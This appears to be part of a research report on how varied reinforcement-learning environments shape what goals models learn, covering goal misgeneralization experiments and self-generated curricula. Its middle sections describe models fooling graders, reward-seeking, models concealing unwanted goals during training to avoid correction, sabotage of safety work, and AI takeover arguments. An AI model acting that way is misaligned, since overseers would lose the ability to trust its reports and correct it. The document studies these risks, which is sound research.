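Companies that sell environments often don't know how their customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to know how much of what customers buy goes into reinforcement learning and how much into examples for imitation. The two can have very different effects, as Huan and colleagues found when they trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems with each method. Some laboratories also build environments themselves, in part to keep their priorities secret.

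A published list of environments would help, but outsiders would also need to know how often each one is used in training. Laboratories usually also change the pre-training data, model size, algorithm and harness between releases. Even with a full description of the mixture, comparing two releases would not show which change caused any difference between them. The laboratories could measure the effect of breadth by training copies of one model on mixtures of different breadth and publishing the results.

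### Do the gains flatten, and is breadth the cause?

Published experiments don't yet show how many environments it takes before adding more stops helping. Zeng and colleagues saw improvement at every size up to 256 environments, but they tested nothing between 16 and 256, so most of the last gain could have come from the first 50 additions or been spread across all of them. Bai and colleagues' results with harnesses differ between benchmarks. On one benchmark, going from one harness to three added 11.4 points, and going from three to 18 added only 4.0. On another, the same two steps added 3.4 and 7.2 points. In Xi and colleagues' experiments with interactive environments, training in a second environment raised scores in the remaining ones by only 0.4 points on average, and training on all five left no unseen environment to test on.

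Difficulty can change how much breadth a model actually gets. Under GRPO, a problem teaches the model something only if its attempts earn different rewards. If the grader gives only pass or fail and each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds half the time will almost always produce a mix of successes and failures. The chance of a mix falls to 28 per cent at a success rate of 2 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. A hundred new environments with a 0.1 per cent success rate would provide about as many useful problems as one or two environments of suitable difficulty. A developer could therefore add many environments and see no benefit because nearly all of them were too hard.

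Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models twice on the same 256 environments, once with the rule that raises difficulty and once with difficulty levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20. All four models did better on held-out puzzles when trained with the rule. After 400 steps under the rule, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. In an environment where a model had reached only level 2, drawing levels evenly would have taken 86 per cent of the problems from levels above that.

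Sancaktar and colleagues found a similar effect within one environment. They trained copies of a model on equal numbers of easy, medium or hard problems. The copy trained on easy problems improved quickly, apparently by overfitting to simple tasks, while the one trained on hard problems succeeded too rarely to learn efficiently. Medium problems gave the best balance, and the copy trained on them scored higher on medium and hard contest problems than the copy trained on easy ones.

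Difficulty doesn't fully explain the benefit of adding environments, though. When Zeng and colleagues compared training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, they used the same rule to adjust each collection's difficulty to what the model could do. The larger collections still produced better results. Breadth itself therefore seems to help with reasoning puzzles, although some of the improvement may come from similarity between the training environments and the test puzzles.

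The effect of quality is harder to judge because developers rarely vary it separately. Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that a few carefully built environments might be worth more than thousands of generated ones, and agree that expert design is often the fastest way to a good environment. They also accept that an agent working in one stable system may need only more tasks in that system. In Bai and colleagues' study, a single demanding harness gave most of the benefit of 18 in Claude Code, which is slight evidence for choosing well over adding more. Developers could test this directly by spending the same amount of money on many rough environments and on a few careful ones, then comparing the resulting models in environments that neither had seen.

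Poor-quality environments may also be harmful as well as wasteful. If 5 per cent of the graders in a collection of 10,000 environments could be fooled, the model could practise fooling them in 500 environments. Updates from those environments would change the same weights as updates from the rest, so adding environments could make a model more capable and also strengthen the wrong goal.

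## Which goal varied training teaches

Training can strengthen the wrong goal even when the graders are accurate. If two goals lead to the same reward on every training task, more training on those tasks can't favour either. Adding environments helps only if the two goals lead to different rewards in some of them.

### When two goals earn the same reward

Suppose one version of a flight-booking agent tries to book the trip the user asked for, while another only tries to reach a confirmation page. If every flight on the training website meets the user's request, both versions book an acceptable flight and earn the same reward. Their rewards differ only on tasks where the website also sells flights the user wouldn't want.

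Let $p$ be the share of training tasks on which the two versions earn different rewards, and $D$ the average amount by which the first version earns more on those tasks. On all other tasks the difference is zero, so the first version's advantage in expected reward is

$$J_{\text{intended}}-J_{\text{proxy}}=pD$$

If 1 per cent of tasks separate the two goals and the intended one earns 0.5 more reward on each, its average advantage across all tasks is only 0.005. If no task separates them, the advantage is zero, however many environments the collection has.

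GRPO can make a small advantage even harder to learn from, because a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. If a model pursues the intended goal in 1 per cent of attempts and otherwise fails the tasks that distinguish the goals, a group of 16 attempts at one of these tasks has about a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If these tasks make up 1 per cent of the total, only about one group in 670 would teach the model to prefer the intended goal.

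*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a formal version of this argument. It assumes that total rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training ends within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If the share of training tasks that distinguish the goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, an agent that pursues only the proxy can meet that standard. If a share $\beta$ of the tasks it meets after training distinguish the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than $C$ in reward on each, the agent can fall short of the best possible average by more than $\beta C$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, $\beta$ at 0.9 and $C$ at 0.8, an agent within 0.01 of the best average in training could fall short by more than 0.72 in use.

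The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent. When two goals lead to the same reward in training, the result depends on which one is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

### The coin at the end of the level

In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. A program generated a wide variety of levels, but it always put the coin at the far right.

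The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Their skills carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. In training, running right had earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20 per cent of levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran on to the end, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. The original training levels also varied, but running right was a good way to find the coin in all of them.

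Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training did not ignore it completely, since they missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have. To find out what else the agents were pursuing, the researchers let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The agents' actions and predictions therefore reflected two different proxies.

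In a maze game, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so their preference for colour must have come from something else in the network or its training.

An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step towards a goal as if it were the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding them for opening chests. Each chest used up one key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested was also drawn to useless keys, but it had not been trained on the grids used in the test.

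To learn the intended goal rather than a proxy, an agent needs some training levels that distinguish the two, and the share it needs varies by game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of such levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner, and in another it had to collect keys and open chests. With ordinary training, agents in both games pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

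Developers can raise the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy without knowing the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that repeatedly pick the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs to an empty corner does badly on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the methods pick those levels more often. In the corner game, all the methods taught agents to go for the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals. In the game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score. The methods also need a grader that scores the distinguishing levels correctly.

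The agents in these experiments were small networks trained from scratch with no description of the goal. A language model gets an instruction with each task and has already learned what coins and flights are, so the intended goal may be easier for it to learn. But success in training can't confirm that the model has learned that goal unless pursuing a different goal would fail on some of the tasks.

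### Goals that fit a broad mixture

An agent that only looked for tests to pass would do badly on most tasks in a mixture of code repair, flight booking, customer service and proofs, so both $p$ and $D$ would be large. Varied training therefore works well against proxies tied to one domain.

At least three possibilities would still fit every environment in the mixture:

| What the model learns | When the grader is sound | When it can fool the grader | In an unfamiliar domain |
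|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the instruction | Does the task | Does the task | Does what the user asks |
| To obtain a high score | Does the task | Fools the grader | Does whatever seems likely to score well |
| A different routine for each context | Does the task | Fools the grader if that worked in similar cases | Depends on which context it resembles |

Some evidence for the third possibility comes from small agents. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals and often switched between them for no obvious reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If the same happens in a language model, its behaviour on an airline's website might depend on whether the page looks more like a shop or a form.

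With perfect graders, a model with any of the three possible goals could earn full reward in every environment. With flawed graders, a model that fools the grader can earn more than one that follows instructions. Suppose a model can fool the grader in 5 per cent of tasks, and on those tasks following the instruction earns 0.6 on average while fooling the grader earns 1. $D$ is then 0.6 − 1, or −0.4, and a model that follows instructions earns 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, less per task on average across all tasks.

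Adding nine times as many tasks with sound graders would shrink this gap to 0.002 but could not reverse it. To reverse it, developers would have to add tasks on which trying to fool the grader lowers the model's reward, for example because a second check catches the attempt.

A model that cheats only in the flawed environments would get as much reward as one that seeks a high score everywhere, so reward can't distinguish these two either. Variety might still favour seeking a high score everywhere. One trick is enough to exploit 500 graders that share a flaw, but if each has a different flaw, learning to work out how each task is graded may be simpler than storing 500 tricks. This applies the earlier argument about storage to cheating, and is equally uncertain.

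### Reasoning about the grader

Some models reason more about grading as training continues. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it considers what hidden tests might check. OpenAI found that metagaming in o3 and newer models increased over some periods of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

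This finding fits the idea that varied training teaches models to look for the grader, since a grader is one of the few things all the environments share. But it doesn't show that the models had made a high score their goal. A model trying to follow the instruction may also think about hidden tests, because they are evidence of what the user wants. The study followed models through training and did not compare broad mixtures with narrow ones.

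Actual cheating did not rise in the same way. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, which is critical of the study, quotes the study's caveat that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. The study also states that metagaming is not harmful in itself, though a model would need it to get around monitoring. The post questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. One transcript comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of questions about the model itself and its circumstances, so reasoning about the situation is part of the task.

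To tell the goals apart, researchers need cases where getting a high score and following the instruction require different actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) proposes measuring reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. An experiment of this kind might convince one copy of a model that graders reward short answers and another copy that they reward long ones. If the two copies answered the same request at different lengths, expected reward would be influencing them. If both gave the length the user asked for, that would be evidence of instruction-following.

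### Arguments for broadly scoped goals

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes what flawed human grading might do to a much more capable model. She imagines a company that trains one model on a wide variety of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. In this scenario, the variety teaches the model to understand the world broadly and plan creatively. The model also learns how the company trains it and how its human evaluators think.

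Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so the model can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Cotra argues that training will therefore push it to "play the training game", which means always appearing safe while manipulating people when that raises its reward. If evaluators catch and punish an attempt, the model may learn either to be honest or to deceive more carefully. Once many copies of the model are deployed and people can no longer follow what they do, taking control could become the best way to secure high reward or achieve almost any other goal.

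Cotra's argument explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to make those models extremely capable, and that the companies take only basic safety measures. If all three assumptions hold, she considers an AI takeover more likely than not. She makes the first and third to simplify the discussion and does not claim that they are true.

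In terms of the formula, Cotra's evaluators make $D$ negative on some tasks. More varied tasks would not correct this if people make similar mistakes in all of them. The added variety might even help the model discover that its reward depends on what people believe.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) ask why training might produce broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They say very broad training could produce such goals, but think they are most likely to arise when a model generalizes beyond its fine-tuning. A model that represents a goal in abstract terms can apply it to situations it has never encountered. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English".

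Ngo and colleagues then ask which goals a model is likely to learn, and expect them to be the ones most consistently correlated with reward. They give three reasons why unwanted goals could be among these:

- Graders may make the same kind of mistake across many tasks. If evaluators reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, a model may learn to be convincing instead of truthful.
- A model may pursue the reward mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records. This can happen even if the grader scores every honest attempt correctly.
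- Something else may accompany success in most tasks. Many tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce acquiring them.

A wider range of tasks would remove many of the accidental correlations described in the third reason, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Ngo and colleagues expect some correlations to remain because resources are useful in most domains. Variety does less to address the other two reasons, since every environment has a reward mechanism and the same people may grade all the tasks.

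Ngo and colleagues also describe a case in which no amount of variety in the training tasks would reveal a model's goal. Suppose a model has a long-term goal its developers don't want, and understands that they would change it if it behaved poorly in training. It would then behave well on every training task to protect its goal. A model with good aims would behave the same way, so $p$ would be zero for almost any hidden goal. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which models kept misbehaving in certain circumstances despite safety training. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, not that ordinary training would create it.

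### Why instruction-following might generalize too

The reasons for expecting broad goals also apply to good goals. Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English, which also followed instructions in French. They think this suggests the model had learned a representation of obedience that was not tied to one language, and that more advanced models might extend it to longer tasks and unfamiliar strategies.

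A broad mixture of tasks should also help. The tasks have little in common, but each one comes with a statement of what the user wants. A model that follows this statement needs no separate goal for code, flights or proofs. It also doesn't have to infer how the grader works, which it usually can't observe. Pre-training text contains many examples of people doing what others ask, so instruction-following may be easier for a model to learn than seeking a high score.

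The French example is still a weak test of this view. InstructGPT could not earn more reward by ignoring a French instruction than by following it, so the example doesn't show whether the model was following instructions or seeking approval. The office-work model that kept to a requirement despite an outdated test is better evidence, but it is only one selected case.

Instruction-following can also generalize further than developers intend. InstructGPT competently answered questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not wanted. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization. The developers intended a goal closer to "be helpful within limits", and the limits may not have generalized as well as the helpfulness. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' agents similarly finished a blocked task by forbidden means.

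### How cheating spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code can give harmful advice and deceive people. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues review this research in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI.

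Jagadeesh and colleagues review a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks through further pre-training, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments whose graders they could exploit. The models reliably learned to do so. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this timing as further support for the view that training on reward hacks changed the models' behaviour broadly, beyond teaching them to hack.

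The formula for $pD$ doesn't predict this. Sabotaging safety research earned nothing extra in training, so reward alone doesn't explain why the models learned it. A common explanation is that a pre-trained model can play many characters, and that rewarding it for cheating makes it more like the kind of character who cheats. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic or hostile characters. Pushing the activations along these directions reliably increases misbehaviour in a wide range of tasks.

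If this explanation is right, the text a model has already been trained on affects which goal a given reward teaches it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes related work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that training models on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made them behave worse. Training on documents about well-behaved AI may have the opposite effect.

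The wording of the training prompt also matters. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later, when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with reward hacking.

The identification argument gives one reason this might work. If the prompt asks the model to exploit the grader, the model follows the instruction by exploiting it. Following instructions and seeking a high score then earn the same reward, so training no longer favours seeking a high score at the user's expense. The character explanation gives a similar answer, because someone who cheats when asked to is not necessarily dishonest.

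### Training good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They had a language model write realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law, education, business and engineering, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and states the remaining risk plainly.

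The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

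They also varied the conversations and the reward:

| Conversations in the 5 per cent | What the reward favoured | Evaluations | Significantly better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | 53 of various kinds | 30 |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 outside health | 14 |
| All domains | Beneficial traits | 10 representative ones | 7 |
| All domains | General helpfulness | The same 10 | 0 |

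The last two rows involve the same varied conversations, but these had no significant effect when the reward favoured only helpfulness and following instructions. Varied situations were therefore not enough, and the grader also had to reward good conduct in them.

Training a model to behave well only in conversations about health made it cheat less when writing code. On impossible coding tasks, which can lead a model to cheat, it scored 40.0 per cent for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 13.6 per cent for the baseline. A model trained on the full set of domains also became less deceptive when using tools, although its training had not rewarded good behaviour during tool use.

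However, the other 95 per cent of the data was a standard mixture that both models shared, so this result isn't evidence that narrow training is enough. A single domain may have changed the model's behaviour only because the mixture had already prepared it for many kinds of task. The paper also doesn't compare training on one domain with training on 12 using the same evaluations, so it can't show whether more domains would have helped.

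The model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9 per cent of responses on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2, and in 2.7 per cent of everyday conversations, up from 1.5. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. To check this, the researchers looked separately at the 16 evaluations based on data from real use. The model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average across all the evaluations was 9.1, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference may arise because real conversations leave less room for improvement, or because the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test.

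The model also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on software engineering, so developers need not give up ability for better conduct. But these gains make the improvement in conduct harder to interpret, because a more capable model may do better on some alignment tests without any change in its goals.

The evaluations also do not show which goal the model had learned. A model that sought high scores might become more honest because it expected graders to reward honesty. The drop in reward hacking counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, since the model may have expected graders to catch reward hacking. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of the evaluations may depend on the same underlying honesty as the training conversations. They see this as part of their hypothesis that a few general tendencies control much of a model's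 behavior.

A comparison of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 gives limited support to the hypothesis that one tendency controls most of a model's conduct. If it did, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, though chance would rarely produce one that high. A single common factor accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Much of the models' behaviour could therefore still depend on context.

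### Whether ability generalizes more readily than good aims

Some researchers expect varied training to produce general ability more reliably than it produces good aims. An agent with false beliefs about how websites work will fail at many tasks, whatever its goal, and lose reward each time. Accurate beliefs and good planning help everywhere, and few alternatives work as well across varied, difficult environments. But agents with many different goals can earn the same high reward, so varied training would determine a model's abilities much more than its goals.

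CoinRun fits this argument, since varied levels taught the agents to avoid obstacles but not to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues list variety as a condition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained on too few situations tends to memorise actions and fails when anything changes. Ngo and colleagues add that improving the world model of an agent with the wrong goal can make the outcome worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards that goal. Broad training could therefore lead an agent to cause harm by achieving the wrong goal, when with narrower training it might have failed harmlessly.

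This argument is about which goals training selects, and it doesn't show that good aims work in fewer situations. Honesty, for example, applies on an airline's website as much as in a code repository. Pre-training may also already favour some goals, so the argument doesn't show that many goals will remain equally likely after training. Agents in CoinRun had no concept of what their designers wanted, whereas a language model has read a great deal about what its designers want.

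Conduct doesn't always seem harder to transfer than ability. Xi and colleagues found that practice in one environment did little to raise success rates in others, while Jagadeesh and colleagues changed conduct across many domains with health conversations that made up 5 per cent of the training data. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Bad conduct can spread just as easily as good, so this generalization would help developers whose graders reward honesty and harm those whose graders reward cheating.

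If reinforcement learning has taught a model to seek high scores, later safety training could remove this tendency or only teach the model to hide it when it expects to be checked. In either case, the model would behave the same way on any task that resembles the safety training. Further training for capabilities might also bring the tendency back.

Developers can design a training mixture to separate the goals instead of relying on variety. They could add tasks in which the model can fool the visible grader but is told not to, with a second grader to penalise it if it does. They could keep similar tasks from other domains for testing. In simple games, tasks that separated the goals had to make up between 1 and 10 per cent of training for agents to learn the intended goal, but these figures may not apply to language models. The second grader would need to catch cheating reliably, or the added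 tasks would reward cheating that neither grader detects.

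## Curricula that generate their own tasks in simulated worlds

If developers hand-wrote every task that separates an intended goal from its proxies, they would have to keep writing harder ones as the model improved. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups built simulated worlds in which software generated the tasks instead. The agents were neural networks with no pre-training on text, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about language models. They do show how a program can choose useful tasks and what an agent learns when it trains on a very large number of goals.

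### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if the things it produces remain both novel and learnable to an observer. Those things might be game levels, agents or aircraft designs. The observer has a model that learns from everything produced up to time $t$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the model's error in predicting what appears at a later time $T$. The two conditions, which must hold for every $t$ and every $T>t$, are

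$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\ \text{ for some } T'>T$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\ \text{ for all } t' \text{ between } t \text{ and } T$$

Novelty means that something harder to predict will always come later, and learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes the future easier to predict.

An endless supply of random levels fails the novelty condition. Suppose a program makes levels on a 10-by-10 grid by tossing a fair coin for each square to decide whether it holds a wall. There are $2^{100}$ equally likely levels, so even an observer who knows the program has a prediction error of 100 bits on each one. Any two levels are likely to differ, but the error is the same for the millionth level as for the first.

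Hughes and colleagues make this point with a television that shows only static. They also consider one that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels. The viewer keeps being surprised, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones, so the learnability condition fails.

Random levels can still teach useful skills, as they did in CoinRun. The definition of open-endedness describes what a system produces over time, not whether an agent trained in it pursues goals well. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. Aircraft designs that a student finds new and instructive might be incomprehensible to a mouse and obvious to a superintelligent alien. Since nobody can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended over a limited period.

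### POET: environments that mutate

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The courses vary in stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations.

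1. **Create courses.** A course can produce offspring once its agent scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker reaches the end. POET copies the course, changes some of its numbers slightly and gives the new course a copy of the agent. It discards the new course if that copy scores below 50 or above 300, because the course is then too hard or too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
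2. **Train the agents.** Each agent practises on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that scored best.
3. **Exchange agents.** At intervals, POET tests every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy replaces the resident.

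In the main runs, POET kept at most 20 courses active and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

The exchanges can help in unexpected ways. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. A copy of it then trained on a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. POET then tried this copy on the original flat course, where it beat the shuffling agent and replaced it. After further training it scored 349 there, while the shuffling agent reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

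Wang and colleagues compared POET with training from scratch on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved. A score of 230 counted as solving a course. The best scores from five attempts at training from scratch were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers moved forward, then froze at the first serious obstacle.

Freezing was the best behaviour those agents had found, because a fall lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost nothing. It doesn't necessarily show a lack of persistence. POET's smaller obstacles gave its agents a chance to learn that carrying on could earn more reward. Whether training makes an agent persistent may therefore depend both on how many kinds of obstacle it meets and on whether any of its early attempts to get past them succeed.

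A simpler curriculum, which made one course gradually harder until it matched a target, often solved the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. Both comparisons are biased in POET's favour, because the researchers took the targets from courses it had already solved. In a fairer test, they ran POET with the exchanges turned off. It then covered less of the range of possible courses and never produced and solved one in the hardest category, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

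POET paired each agent with one course, so the experiment doesn't show that any single agent became good at everything. Obstacles also had maximum sizes and the walker's body never changed, so POET would eventually run out of new challenges. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimization.

### PAIRED: a designer rewarded by regret

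POET uses score limits of 50 and 300, hand-picked for one walking task. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaces such limits with a comparison between two agents. Its method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: a designer that builds environments, a learner (the "protagonist") that trains in them, and a second agent (the "antagonist") that shows what is achievable.

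In their maze experiments, the designer places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. Both agents attempt the maze several times. The designer's reward is an estimate of the learner's regret, the gap between the best possible result and the learner's own:

$$\text{regret}\approx\max_{\text{attempts}}U(\text{antagonist})-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{attempts}}U(\text{learner})$$

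Here $U$ is the total reward from an attempt. Training changes the designer and the antagonist to increase this number and the learner to reduce it.

A numerical example shows which mazes earn the designer a reward. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point minus 0.01 for each step taken, and failing earns nothing. The last column gives the designer's reward under minimax training, an older method in which the designer tries only to minimize the learner's score.

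| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Learner's average score | Designer's reward in PAIRED | Designer's reward in minimax training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| One wall, 20 steps | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long maze, 60 steps | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PAIRED designer gets no reward for the sealed maze because the antagonist can't solve it either. Under minimax training, the designer gets the highest possible reward for that maze, however good the learner becomes. PAIRED gives its highest reward for the maze with one wall, which is the easiest maze the learner still fails. Once the learner can get around the wall, the designer no longer gets a reward for that maze and has to build a harder one.

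The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. A solvable maze that neither agent solves also scores zero, so the designer isn't rewarded for building it, even if it would be useful practice. Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly respond as well as they can, the learner's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. They note that training several networks against each other may never reach such an equilibrium.

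They tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent after minimax training and none after training on randomly placed obstacles. In another, called Maze, the PAIRED learners reached the goal in 18 per cent of trials, and the other two groups never reached it. Random placement rarely produces long walls, so learners trained that way had little practice with corridors. All the methods generally did well in simpler layouts.

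This is evidence that the choice of tasks matters even when the range of possible tasks stays the same. But in every test the agent still had to reach a green square on a grid, so the results don't measure transfer to a different kind of goal.

### XLand: one agent and many goals

DeepMind used generated tasks to train a single agent for many goals in XLand, a three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms, movable objects and up to three players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). A task combines a layout, a goal for each player and the other players' behaviour.

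Each goal is a logical formula built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, being near a yellow pyramid or seeing an opponent. A goal can list several options, each with several conditions. If $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 when it is false, the reward at each moment is

$$r=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}$$

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if any option is fully met. For the goal "hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent", an agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one earns nothing unless it sees the opponent. The agent receives the formula and a first-person image as input. It doesn't see its reward, so it must work out from the image whether it has met the goal.

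A goal has three options of three conditions each, built from about 200 relations, which allows more than $10^{18}$ goals and $10^{37}$ two-player games. Layouts of 9 by 9 tiles add more than $10^{16}$ possible landscapes. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games.

Most possible tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful at any given time. Before using a task, the software therefore ran ten attempts by the agent and ten by a random policy. It kept the task if the agent seldom scored highly but usually beat the random policy by some margin, and if the random policy did badly. The software also adjusted these thresholds during training by copying the settings of the agents that did best on separate validation tasks.

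Both PAIRED and XLand's filter would reject the maze in the table with the sealed goal, but only XLand's filter would reject the maze with one wall, because a learner that always fails there does no better than chance. PAIRED can pick tasks slightly too hard for the learner because it compares the learner with a stronger agent. XLand uses a weaker agent for the comparison, so it picks tasks on which the learner has already made some progress.

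The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held out of training. It earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is a low standard, because the agent needs to meet its goal for only one of the 900 time steps in an attempt. On 42 tasks written by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, the agent met its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps.

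When Stooke and colleagues removed only the filter on training tasks, a measure of performance on the agent's weaker test tasks fell by about 65 per cent. Both versions drew on the same enormous range of tasks, so the loss came from how the software chose among them. A wide range of tasks may therefore teach an agent little if the tasks are badly timed.

### AdA: learning over repeated attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, trained in a successor world, XLand2, which had 25 billion task variants. The training software prioritized tasks the agent seemed likely to learn from. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports how AdA and human players did on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on, with both given several tries at each.

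AdA and the human players both improved with more trials. AdA's scores rose on over 80 per cent of the tasks, and on most tasks they rose at least as steeply as the human players' scores. Repeated trials give better evidence about adaptation than a single score, because the first trial shows roughly what the agent can do at the start and later trials show what it has gained from experience.

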